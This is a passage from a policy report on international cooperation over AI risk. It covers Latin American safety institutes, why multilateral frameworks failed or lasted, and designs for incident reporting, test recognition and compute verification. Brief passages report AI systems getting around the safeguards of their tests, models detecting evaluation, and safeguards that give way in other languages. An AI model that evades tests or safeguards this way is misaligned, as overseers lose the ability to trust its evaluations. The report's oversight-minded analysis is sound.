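The case for putting present harms first is fairly strong. The paper cites a 255 per cent rise in deepfake incidents in the region between 2023 and 2024. The figure comes from Sumsub, which sells identity checks and so benefits from concern about deepfakes, but a rise is believable. A Latin American government can prosecute fraud and warn its citizens about fake videos, but it can do much less about how a foreign company trains its models.

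The regional summits also give little room to severe risks because science and technology ministries dominate them, with support from UNESCO, whose work on AI centres on ethics. Foreign ministries usually handle weapons talks, and other agencies deal with cyberattacks. No ministry or agency is clearly responsible for a subject such as an AI agent that escapes a laboratory.

Yet the region is exposed to such dangers. In 2022 criminals using ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays, disrupted Costa Rica's tax and customs systems so badly that the government declared a national emergency. That attack did not require advanced AI. In November 2026, according to EconoTimes, a Microsoft executive told the UN Security Council that attackers now typically need less than 24 hours to exploit a newly discovered software flaw. Agencies that take weeks to install updates would be easy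 targets.

Work on access and work on severe risk can overlap. The national AI institutes found that safeguards vary with the language, so a model that refuses a dangerous request in English might comply with it in Portuguese or Quechua. Latin American testers could find such failures more easily than foreign laboratories could, and they could also check whether a medical chatbot gives sound advice in those languages.

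### A regional network and a shared institute

Levy Daniel argued that Latin America's regional initiatives should be able to take part in the international network of AI safety institutes, and that regional safety institutes could help countries with few resources. The Globethics paper proposes laboratories that would test and audit AI systems, accept one another's results and cooperate with the same international network. It also calls for shared computing infrastructure and a mechanism led by civil society and academia to check whether governments act on the recommendations.

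Neither proposal gives a budget for an institute or laboratory, names a host, or estimates how many specialists it would need. Canada's commitment of 50 million Canadian dollars over five years to its own AI safety institute gives a rough idea of the cost. If the nine governments in the table split that amount equally, each would pay about 1.1 million Canadian dollars a year, far less than Mexico plans to spend on its supercomputer.

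A new institute would find it harder to recruit staff than to raise money. People who can test an advanced model can often earn much more at a foreign company, sometimes without leaving home. CENIA found that advanced skills are scarce, so the institute might have to hire its first employees away from the universities that train new specialists. Borrowing staff from national agencies for short postings would reduce this problem, and ABACC already staffs its inspections in a similar way.

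Several places could host the institute. Santiago has CENIA and its experience with Latam-GPT, Montevideo has UNESCO's regional office, and Brazil has the region's largest pool of researchers. Wherever it is based, the institute would depend partly on one government's goodwill. Ecuador took back UNASUR's headquarters after relations worsened, so the founders would need to agree in advance on what happens to the staff, equipment and data if the host leaves.

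A network of national laboratories would avoid some of these problems. Suppose a Chilean laboratory tests a medical chatbot in Spanish and a Brazilian one tests it in Portuguese. Peru could use the Chilean results without repeating the tests, and if Brazil withdrew, the Chilean laboratory could keep testing. However, the laboratories would first have to agree on methods, as the international institutes learned from their joint tests. Countries without a laboratory would also need some say in what the others test.

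Access to closed models would be a problem under either design. To win a large government contract, a company might let a regional laboratory examine its product, but it has less reason to show an unreleased model to officials in Montevideo than to officials in Washington or London. The laboratories could begin by testing models that anyone can download and systems that Latin American governments already use, without waiting for an invitation to the international network.

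### The obstacles to binding rules

In addition to laboratories, the Globethics paper calls for a binding international instrument with a monitoring body and regular reports by governments. It also calls for more countries to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention. It describes the convention as open to all states, but Brazil and Chile would need an invitation.

Binding regional rules are unlikely soon. Levy Daniel pointed out that new governments in Latin America often discard what their predecessors agreed, and that the regional declarations don't force anyone to comply. Brazil and Argentina also want different things. A treaty strict enough for supporters of Brazil's bill would undercut the light regulation that Milei offers investors, and one that suited him would add little to existing law.

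Trade relations with the United States make agreement harder still. In November 2025 Washington announced frameworks for trade deals with Argentina and El Salvador that included commitments on digital trade. Under the frameworks, either country can still pass an AI law, but its government would probably hesitate to adopt regional rules that American companies regarded as discriminatory.

National laws could still become more alike without a treaty, because many legislators start from the same European model. They also meet at regional parliamentary summits on digital governance, the fourth of which Uruguay's Chamber of Deputies hosted in March 2026 with the UN-backed Internet Governance Forum (2026). But the European law is written for regulators with more staff and money than most Latin American countries have. Levy Daniel would prefer rules based on human rights, with assessments of how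 AI systems affect them, because the European approach allows some risks to rights if companies meet certain conditions.

Governments could set up a shared institute before they agree on any such rules, since testing a downloadable model requires no new law. But without a binding right of access like ABACC's, the institute could examine a company's closed systems only as far as the company allowed.

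## Why some frameworks failed and others lasted

A shared Latin American AI institute could turn out like ABACC, which has checked nuclear plants for more than three decades, or like UNASUR, which lost most of its members within 12 years of its founding. The table compares those two with the other main frameworks.

| Framework | Decision rule | Verification | Benefit to members | Reliance on one power | How it weakened | State in late 2026 |
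|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTO appeals court | Consensus to appoint judges | Rulings on complaints | Enforceable market access | High: the US blocked it alone | Empty seats | Closed since 2019; 34 participants use a substitute |
| New START | Both parties agree | Inspections, data, satellites | Limits on a rival's arsenal | Total: only two parties | Inspections stopped, then it expired | Ended in February |
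| UN Security Council | Nine votes and no veto | Expert panels, field missions | Authority for joint action | High: five vetoes, large US arrears | Vetoes, fewer unanimous votes | Active but divided |
| Treaty of Tlatelolco | Mostly majority votes | IAEA inspections | No nuclear arms next door | Low | Late reports, little money | In force for 33 states |
| ABACC | Two countries with equal seats | Inspections, accounting | Proof of peaceful use | Needs both countries | No clear sign | Working to schedule |
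| UNASUR | Consensus | None | Mediation in crises | Low | Vacant top post, then exits | Barely exists |
| CELAC | Consensus | None | A regional voice | Low | Missed summits, failed statements | Meets, agrees on little |
| AI summits | Each state chooses whether to sign | None | Contacts, investment | High: depends on the host | Weaker texts | Next summit in 2027 |
| UN AI panel and dialogue | Assembly can vote | None | Shared assessments | Moderate: most data is American | US opposition | Working; review in 2027 |
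| US–China AI understandings | Both governments agree | None | Warning of accidents | Total | Conflicting accounts | Channel announced |
| Autonomous weapons talks | Consensus | Not yet agreed | Limits on others' weapons | High: one state can block | 13 years without a treaty | Drafting until 2028 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Each state ratifies | Reports, national oversight | Common legal standards | Low | Slow ratification | No ratifications in its first year |

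Several explanations for these failures are in circulation. A good one should also fit the frameworks that lasted.

### Shifting power

China's growth is a major reason the United States lost interest in nuclear limits that bound only itself and Russia. It also made the United States angrier at the WTO, which China joined in 2001. Research on withdrawals by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas supports this general idea. Countries that leave organizations, they find, often want different policies from the other members and are often losing power relative to them. A declining state expects a worse bargain later, so it has reason to make threats or leave now, while a rising state can wait.

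Shifts in the balance of power, such as China's rise, explain the WTO dispute less well. Many of the complaints about Washington's use of zeroing in anti-dumping cases came from American allies such as the EU, Japan and Mexico, and the first judge Washington removed was South Korean. China had no part in the collapse of the Open Skies Treaty. Russia's Security Council vetoes depend on which wars it is fighting or backing, regardless of its relative power. UNASUR broke up after elections brought in new governments in its member states, although the balance of power in South America had hardly changed.

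### Backlash against trade

Many American voters blamed trade agreements for lost factory jobs, which made the WTO hard to defend. In 2016 both main presidential candidates opposed the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement between the United States and 11 other countries. The backlash helps explain why Biden kept the block on appointing WTO judges, since he had little to gain at home from restoring a court that had ruled against American duties.

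Anger about trade does not explain how the United States began blocking appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body. The Obama administration refused to reappoint Seung Wha Chang to the court three months after signing the Trans-Pacific Partnership in February 2016, so it was promoting trade while punishing the court. Anger about trade also has no obvious connection with missile inspections or vetoes over Syria.

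Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find no systematic link between populism or nationalism and withdrawals from international organizations, because many nationalist governments stay in the organizations they criticize. But their data cover only exits, and a nationalist government can also damage an organization from inside by blocking appointments or withholding its dues. The finding therefore doesn't rule out nationalism as a cause of the WTO's troubles.

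### Rules that let one member block

Most of the stalled frameworks made decisions by consensus. That rule allowed one government to block 132 others at the WTO, left UNASUR without a secretary-general, and has kept the autonomous weapons talks from opening treaty negotiations.

Veto power alone does not explain why some frameworks failed. WTO members filled Appellate Body vacancies by consensus for two decades, though sometimes late. ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine nuclear safeguards agency, has kept working even though neither country can outvote the other. New START expired on the date set in its text, which required no one to block a decision.

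A blocking rule explains how a quarrel can stop an institution, but not why the quarrel started. If WTO members had been able to elect judges to its appeals court by majority vote, the court would probably still be hearing appeals. But the United States would still have disliked its rulings, and might have ignored them or left the WTO.

### Institutions that outgrew their mandate

Overreach by the WTO's Appellate Body was probably not the main reason the United States turned against it. American governments of both parties have accused the body of inventing obligations, and they had a reasonable case on zeroing. But the United States accepted neither David Walker's 2019 draft nor the substitute appeals arrangement, though both included limits on overreach.

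The explanation does not generalize well beyond the WTO. New START's inspectors did what the treaty allowed, and UNASUR did too little. Researchers disagree about whether powerful organizations drive members away. In their review of earlier work, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas cite Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild (2021), who found more withdrawals from organizations with greater authority, and Dijkstra and Ghassim (2024), who found no relationship.

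Taking on new work can even rescue an organization. West African governments founded ECOWAS in 1975 to integrate their economies, but it achieved little on trade. In 1990 it turned to security and intervened in Liberia's civil war. Gray writes that many then came to regard its peacekeeping as the most effective in Africa. However, its political role later led Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger to leave, after ECOWAS suspended them over military coups.

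### Unequal representation

Latin America and Africa have no permanent seats on the Security Council, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons that it forbids to everyone else. These inequalities cause resentment, but the governments that most often block decisions and leave agreements are the ones with the most influence.

Argentina and Brazil joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and 1998, although it still divided its members into nuclear and non-nuclear states, a division they had objected to. Equal terms have not protected other frameworks, such as New START, which set identical limits for the United States and Russia, or UNASUR and CELAC, which gave every government the same right to object.

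Unequal representation better explains why new agreements are hard to finish. In the pandemic talks, developing countries have held out for a share of vaccines because doses reached them slowly during COVID-19.

### What large studies can and cannot add

These cases are few and prominent, so they may give a distorted picture. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas counted 488 exits since 1914 in data covering 198 countries and 534 organizations. About four-fifths were withdrawals, and the rest suspensions. Withdrawals rose around the Second World War and again from 1949 to 1952, when Soviet-bloc governments left several global bodies.

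One country's departure from an international organization seldom leads others to leave, though the risk is higher when a powerful state leaves. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight countries had followed by 2017. Argentina's decision to follow the United States out of the World Health Organization (WHO) has not yet led to a comparable series of departures.

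The United States has left UNESCO and returned twice, and is due to leave again on 31 December 2026. UNESCO supports Latin America's AI summits, so even a temporary US absence could affect them if it reduces the agency's budget.

In a 2024 study of 532 organizations from 1909 to 2014, later extended to 2020, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no general link between withdrawals and the death of organizations. The exit of a founding member raised the risk of death, but organizations were more likely to survive after an economically powerful state left. The case histories suggest this may be because the organization reforms to win the state back or because the remaining members find it easier to agree. The United States was both a founding member of the WHO and an economic power, so the two findings point in opposite directions on how its exit would affect the WHO's survival.

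Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's 2020 study found that 218 of 561 international organizations founded between 1815 and 2005, or 39 per cent, had died by 2015. Those that died lasted 23 years on average. Technical and scientific bodies lasted longer than most, and global organizations lasted much longer than regional ones. Regional organizations in the Americas were about six times as likely to die as global ones. Only four of the 218 ended because their founding treaty expired, so New START, which ended that way, would have been unusual among them.

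*What Kills International Organizations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2021) emphasized outside shocks as a cause of death. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) found that major organizations die at much lower rates than minor ones, with only 21 major organizations dying since 1815. But governments can leave a large institution open long after they stop using it, so a low death rate does not mean that major organizations are healthy.

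Gray's 2018 study tried to measure this for 70 economic organizations between 1948 and 2013. Gray estimated how much each organization's members should trade given the size of their economies, the distance between them and similar factors. An organization that still operates counts as alive if its members trade at least as much as estimated, and as a zombie if they trade less. This is a rough test, since a war or a bad harvest could reduce trade however well the organization worked.

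Gray argued that organizations stay active when they attract good staff and let them act independently. ABACC partly fits, because it uses specialists from the nuclear sectors of Argentina and Brazil. The WTO's appeals court is a counterexample. It had capable staff and considerable independence, but the United States objected partly to that independence.

A 2026 update by Gray distinguishes organizations whose members do not want them to act from those that lack the staff or money to do so. Extra money could help the UN's peacekeeping missions, but it would not reopen the WTO's appeals court, which needs American consent. Gray's examples of revival include the World Bank and the OECD. The Bank did little besides finance individual projects in the 1950s, but it became far more active after its leaders took up development research and policy in the 1960s.

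These studies cannot establish why a particular framework failed. If a founder's exit doubled an organization's risk of ceasing to exist from 1 to 2 per cent a year, about 98 of 100 such organizations would still survive the year, and the statistics could not identify the other two in advance. The studies also give every organization equal weight, so leaving the International Lead and Zinc Study Group counts as much as leaving the WHO.

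The definition of an organization also limits what data on withdrawals can show. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas include only treaty-based organizations with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings, which excludes New START, ABACC and the AI summits. The WTO is included, but a dataset of withdrawals would miss the worst damage to it, which the United States did without leaving.

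### Three agreements that moved forward

WTO members adopted an agreement on fisheries subsidies by consensus in 2022, and it took effect in September 2025 after two-thirds of them had accepted it. The agreement bans subsidies for illegal fishing, for most fishing of overfished stocks, and for fishing on parts of the high seas that no regional body manages. China, the EU and the United States have all accepted it.

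The agreement shows that the WTO can still make rules for major powers, but members reached it by postponing the hardest issue, subsidies that help build oversized fleets. They are still negotiating on that issue, and if they have not agreed on fuller rules by September 2029, the agreement will end unless they decide to keep it.

The High Seas Treaty has had a faster start. It creates a way to protect marine life in the two-thirds of the ocean outside any country's jurisdiction, and it took effect on 17 January 2026. Six countries, including Australia, Canada and Germany, ratified it in one week in September, bringing the total to 100, according to *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026), a statement from the High Seas Alliance, a coalition that campaigned for the treaty. The first conference of the parties is due in January 2027.

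Only parties can vote at that conference, which gives governments a reason to ratify the treaty quickly. South Africa signed it in June 2025 but will probably miss the chance to vote when the conference opens, according to *SA risks being benched as world decides who controls the high seas* (Walters, 2026). A single objector will have less power there than at the WTO because, if consensus fails, parties can create a protected area by a three-quarters majority. A government that objects can opt out only on limited grounds.

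China has ratified the High Seas Treaty. The United States signed it in 2023 but has not ratified it, and Russia did not sign. The treaty exempts warships and leaves most fishing rules to existing bodies, so it restricts a major power less than a limit on missiles would. Its members have yet to create a protected area, and the number of ratifications is weak evidence of how well governments will enforce one.

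The WHO's Pandemic Agreement is the least complete of the three. Members adopted it in May 2025, after the United States announced it would leave the WHO. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the remaining governments might not have agreed on such a broad binding treaty if the United States had stayed. That is plausible for the main text, but members still haven't finished the annex on sharing pathogens, which is delaying signature.

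In May 2026 the WHO's members gave negotiators up to another year to finish the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex, according to PAHO, the organization's office for the Americas. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, described calm talks in September that produced no consensus on which pathogens the annex should cover, which laboratories and databases should take part, or how to set up its advisory group. Governments renewed their promise to finish by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). The treaty will then need 60 ratifications to take effect.

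### General decline or trouble with the great powers

The evidence for a general decline in multilateral frameworks is weak. Exits are not becoming more common, 100 countries joined an ocean treaty in about three years, and most of the WTO's committees still do routine work. The clearest failures are mostly in frameworks that restrained the United States or Russia on something their leaders cared about, such as import duties, missiles or a war.

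American choices about membership fit this pattern. The United States is staying in the UN, where it has a veto, and in the World Bank, where it has the largest share of votes, but it plans to leave 66 other bodies. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas interpret this as an à la carte approach, in which the United States drops smaller bodies that give it less influence and do not suit the current administration's policies.

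Some cases don't fit this pattern. UNASUR and CELAC stalled because their members' presidents disagreed, though neither restrained a great power. Five European countries left the landmine ban because they feared Russia. Great powers also agreed to some constraints. China accepted the fisheries agreement despite having the world's largest distant-water fishing fleet, and after suspending New START, Russia said it would keep notifying the United States of missile launches.

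Two of the earlier explanations together account for most of the failures. An important member stops wanting what the framework does, and the framework's rules or small membership let it stop the work. China's rise helped change what Washington wanted in the nuclear case, and elections helped change what governments wanted in South America. Where other members can continue without the reluctant state, as they have with the High Seas Treaty, the framework may become less effective but does not have to stop.

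### What the lasting cases have in common

Only the Treaty of Tlatelolco and ABACC have served their main purpose for more than 25 years without a marked decline. They are barely separate cases, since both keep nuclear weapons out of the same region, rely on the IAEA, and have Argentina and Brazil as central members. The features they share can therefore only suggest hypotheses about why some frameworks last.

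The members of both frameworks had largely decided to give up nuclear weapons before the rules bound them, so complying required little sacrifice. Inspectors can check whether members are keeping their main promise, and a separate international agency reviews the results. Most of the work is routine and technical, and no outside power has a vote.

UNASUR was also a regional body that excluded the great powers and treated its members as equals, yet it split, so those features cannot be enough to make a framework last. It lacked a specific promise that anyone could verify, and it depended on summits. But it also dealt with more divisive subjects, such as Venezuela's government, and might have split even with a better design. Governments may find it easier to build lasting institutions for problems they already agree on.

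Some younger arrangements share a few of these features. The WTO's substitute appeals system lets willing members continue without the United States, and the scientists who write the International AI Safety Report do not need governments to approve their findings. The appeals system is six years old and the report's first full edition appeared less than two years ago, while the defunct organizations on Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's list lasted an average of 23 years.

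## Institutional designs for cooperation on AI risk

Most of the older frameworks weakened after an important member stopped supporting their purpose. The terms of an AI agreement can change what a government gains by joining and how much damage it does by leaving, but they cannot make it care about AI risk.

### A small example

Suppose ten states are each deciding whether to require safeguards for advanced AI. Each state that adopts them gives up 3 units of benefit and provides 1 unit to every state, including itself. If all ten adopt, each gains 10 − 3 = 7 units. But whatever the others do, a state that adopts loses 3 units and gets only 1 back from its own safeguards. It would be 2 units better off not adopting, so no state adopts.

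A minimum-participation clause can lead some of them to join. Suppose a treaty takes effect only when four states have ratified it, and three already have. The next state gets nothing if it stays out, but if it joins, the treaty takes effect and that state gets 4 − 3 = 1. A fifth state has no such reason to join, because it already gets 4 without contributing and would get only 5 − 3 = 2 as a member. The treaty would probably stop at four members, with six free-riders who are better off than the members.

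Setting the minimum at ten would give everyone 7, but a single holdout could then block the treaty. The waiver in the Treaty of Tlatelolco avoided that problem.

A club benefit, such as chips that only members can buy, works without a minimum number of members. Without the benefit, a state loses 2 on balance by joining, so a benefit above 2 makes joining worthwhile whatever the others do. A state that cares less about AI risk needs a larger one. If it values each adoption at only 0.5, it loses 2.5 by joining, so the benefit has to exceed 2.5.

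The example leaves out hidden defection. A state could join, collect the club benefit and secretly skip the safeguards, for a net gain of 2 over complying. If the club benefit is 4 and members expel any cheat they discover, a state is better off cheating when the chance of discovery is below one half.

It also leaves out racing. If staying out while rivals hold back gives a state a lead worth 5, it loses 7 in total by joining, far more than the club benefit of 4. Real states are also unequal, so four small countries could satisfy the clause and barely reduce AI risk. An AI treaty would have to count computing power instead of countries, or name the states it needs.

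### The Montreal Protocol as a precedent

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, combined a participation clause with a club benefit. It took effect only after at least 11 parties accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. Members then banned imports of the chemicals from countries outside the treaty. Later they also stopped exporting the chemicals to those countries and stopped buying products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A manufacturer in a country that stayed out therefore risked losing its supplies and its export markets.

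The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals gave developing countries ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to pay the added cost. If a factory using the old chemical would cost $10 million and one using a substitute $12 million, the fund could cover the $2 million difference. Rich and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on its board. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had held out for this kind of help, and every UN member now belongs.

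The likeness to AI is closest for advanced chips, which few companies can make and which members could withhold from outsiders. It fails in other respects:

- Chemical companies could sell substitutes for the banned products, but nobody offers a safe substitute for the strategic lead that governments hope to gain from AI.
- Members could do without goods from most outsiders. If the United States and China stayed out of an AI treaty, the members would depend on them for chips and models.
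- A model's weights can cross a border as a file, so customs officers cannot stop them.
- Cheating on ozone leaves traces in the air. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned chemical were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. A secret training run leaves no such trace.

Ozone depletion and AI also develop at different speeds. In 1985, governments agreed to a convention that committed them to research on the ozone layer, and two years later they added limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) argues that AI moves too fast for this order, and proposes imposing limits first and letting a new organization work out when to relax them.

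### Shared incident reporting

Under a reporting agreement, a developer would tell its government about a serious incident, and the government would send other members a standard report describing what the system did, which safeguards failed and how to stop it.

In September 2026, a declaration led by Finland and Norway, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, warned that capable systems had already got around the safeguards of their tests. Its signatories want governments to share reports of serious incidents, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). For *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, Ebner, Jamal and colleagues surveyed and interviewed experts, with Latin America as their main case. They concluded that incident reporting is among the most feasible kinds of cooperation in the near future because it does not require sharing sensitive technical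 details or computing power.

The rules for reporting nuclear accidents provide a precedent. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, and Swedish instruments picked up the fallout first. Governments adopted a convention on early notification that September, and it took effect a month later. If an accident could affect other countries, the convention requires the member to tell them what happened, where and when. The US–China incident channel could do something similar for AI, but only between those two countries.

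Companies may hide AI incidents because a report can bring lawsuits or reveal a weakness to attackers. Aviation has partly solved this problem. In the United States, pilots send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally does not use the reports to punish them. Companies could likewise report AI incidents privately to the governments that need to act, with a public summary later. Confidentiality will not persuade a company to report an incident it wants to hide, so each government also needs a law that requires reporting.

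### Mutual recognition of safety tests

If ten countries each test the same 20 models, they carry out 200 evaluations. Under mutual recognition, an approved laboratory in one country would test each model by an agreed method, and the other nine countries would accept the results. That would take 20 evaluations, and members could use some of the resources saved to repeat a sample. Each government would still decide whether a model's results were good enough.

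The Globethics paper, written by Latin American organizations, proposed this for their own region. Chemical safety provides a working example. Since 1981, OECD members have accepted one another's laboratory data on chemicals if the laboratory follows common rules and submits to inspections. Argentina and Brazil take part fully, although neither belongs to the OECD.

Mutual recognition risks leading every member to rely on the same flawed test. Foreign regulators had relied heavily on American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX before two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. European officials then insisted on their own review before letting the plane fly in Europe again. Tests of AI are less mature than tests of aircraft, and some models can detect when they are being evaluated. Members could reduce the risk by recognizing only tests that several laboratories have reproduced, and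 by keeping the right to suspend recognition. At first, the reproduction requirement would exclude many tests for the most severe risks, so mutual recognition would be most useful for matters such as performance in different languages.

### A body to verify data centres and training runs

The September declaration suggested an international body that would verify compliance and convene governments when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. Hallas (2026), in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, noted that the body resembled a proposal by Anthropic. The usual precedent is the IAEA, and ABACC, the nuclear inspection agency run by Argentina and Brazil, shows that two former rivals can run inspections together.

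Inspectors would check computing power because they cannot measure danger directly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that governments would ideally ban dangerous AI itself, but that nobody understands the dangers well enough to write such a rule. Large training runs therefore serve as a proxy for dangerous AI.

#### What inspectors could check now

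Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and divided the job into three tasks: finding existing chips, tracking new ones, and ensuring that known chips do only permitted work. Small groups of hidden chips are much harder to find than large ones. The table uses the H100, an Nvidia chip that analysts treat as a standard unit. The last column gives the estimated time each group would need to perform 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, the strictest training limit in the eight proposals, assuming that each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second.

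| H100 chips | What an outsider could see | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Unusually large cooling equipment, usually visible by satellite | 3 days |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel | 1 month |
| 100 | A 12-metre container | 10 months |

A group of chips too small for satellites to find could therefore break the strictest limit within a year. Deliberate concealment makes detection even harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

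Tracking new chips is more promising. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced chips, three firms make the memory they need, and one Dutch firm makes the essential production machines. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

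Inspectors may soon be able to tell from outside what a known chip is doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached a sensor to the power supply of one chip and trained a monitor on declared work to flag anything else. In the main test, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

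The result is strong, but Kimpson used only one chip and a very small model, and the method needs an honest recording of the declared work for comparison. At the same false alarm rate per chip, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine signals from many chips before acting on any of them.

#### What needs new hardware

Ansari (2026) rated 20 possible mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Some, such as cloud companies' billing records and rough measurements of electricity use, are available today. The mechanisms most useful for a treaty, such as a tamper-resistant meter inside each chip that counts its operations, are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. By then, more companies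 may be able to make advanced chips, which would make tracking harder.

#### How to protect secrets

Neither the United States nor China will let inspectors copy its companies' models. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device would turn the traffic into hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the data but do not reveal the data themselves. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the operator could monitor the line to make sure nothing else got out.

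Inspectors would later choose some hashes at random. The operator would have to send the corresponding data to a secure facility, which would rerun the work and report whether the result matched. If one record in 1,000 were false, 3,200 random checks would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

Reruns used to be inconclusive, because AI chips can produce slightly different results each time and a cheat could blame any mismatch on this noise. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) demonstrates that reruns can match exactly for models that are answering requests. The gateway device is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, which is very cheap for a government.

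Sceptics can fairly say that this is much weaker than nuclear inspection. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms inspectors measure physical objects against objective standards, while there is no comparable way to detect a harmful outcome from AI in advance. Ansari replies that it may be enough for tampering to leave evidence, as it does with the IAEA's seals, even if cheating remains possible. This is a good answer for large, declared data centres, but not for chips that inspectors never find.

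### Access in return for safeguards

Countries with advanced chips and models could offer them to governments that secure their data centres, test AI systems and report incidents. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) suggests access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses as one reward for joining a treaty. France's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also links safety and access, describing AI that is safe and "widely available to all".

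The Non-Proliferation Treaty rests on a similar exchange. Countries that give up nuclear weapons keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the IAEA helps them use it. The Montreal Protocol's fund is a better model for funding, because it paid for specific changes and gave recipients half the seats on its board.

American critics worry that sharing the technology would help China catch up. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic, told senators that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most important controllable factor in whether China could close the gap. A bargain could address part of this concern by offering computing time in monitored data centres rather than the chips themselves. The supplier could then see roughly what members were doing and cut off any that broke the rules.

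But the supplier could cut off an honest member. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to end all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. In the ten-state example, a club benefit of 4 with an even chance of disappearing is worth only 2 on average, which is too little to justify joining. Chile or Brazil would need guaranteed notice before a cutoff, or at least two suppliers.

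### Opt-in agreements inside a universal forum

Governments that want to go further than the UN AI dialogue could sign their own agreement, report on it at the dialogue, and let others join later on the same terms. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes the broader case for combining universal and selective bodies. In its account, several institutions would share four jobs: assessing the science, setting standards, spreading the benefits and protecting collective security.

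This arrangement would let each body specialize and choose suitable members, and governments could start before negotiating a treaty. But with nobody in charge, the bodies may duplicate some work and neglect other tasks, and a dissatisfied government could turn to another body or set up a rival. That may already be happening. In July 2026, 29 countries signed a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026).

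A regime complex for AI already exists, so it is useful to ask how to connect its parts. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) describes a tension in the UN dialogue between including everyone and agreeing on more than the minimum. Opt-in agreements could ease this tension, but they would have to work without the whole membership's permission, as the WTO's interim appeal arrangement does.

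Poorer countries may object to having to follow rules written by a few governments. Open membership would only partly answer this objection, because countries that joined later would have to accept a text already written. The founders could do more by inviting outsiders to comment on drafts and by scheduling a revision once membership has doubled.

### A treaty to limit the most dangerous development

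Scher and colleagues have published one of the most detailed treaty proposals. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until someone can build it safely. The main rules are:

- No training run may exceed 10<sup>24</sup> operations.
- Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations need approval and monitoring.
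- Any group of more than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility.
- Governments restrict research that would lead towards superintelligence or undermine verification.

The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council, which could later admit other powerful states. Members would use export controls and sanctions against countries that refused to stop, and might even disrupt their projects.

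The treaty's limits are severe. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, four times as many as the treaty would allow. Some other proposals are looser. Koopmanschap and Barten found proposed outright bans that started anywhere from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations, a thousandfold range.

Scher and colleagues include the restrictions on research because better methods make a fixed limit on computing less effective. They cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, work that once needed 10,000 chips would need about 41 after five years.

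Finke considers the 1991 START treaty perhaps the closest precedent, since it combined numerical limits with detailed verification. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty is also relevant because it limited ships that nobody had built yet. Neither restricted a technology with as many civilian uses as AI.

Scher and colleagues accept that the United States and China do not want such a treaty, but argue that leaders would want one if they understood the danger, and that governments could build up to it in stages. They say that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify the sacrifices involved. This is a powerful argument for anyone who accepts that estimate, but experts disagree widely about the odds. A government that thinks the danger is remote would be giving up medical and economic gains for little in return.

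Monitoring researchers and computers could also help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence in the hands of one company would concentrate power far more than monitoring would. Even if they are right, the monitoring could still do harm. Threatening to disrupt another country's laboratory could also start a conflict.

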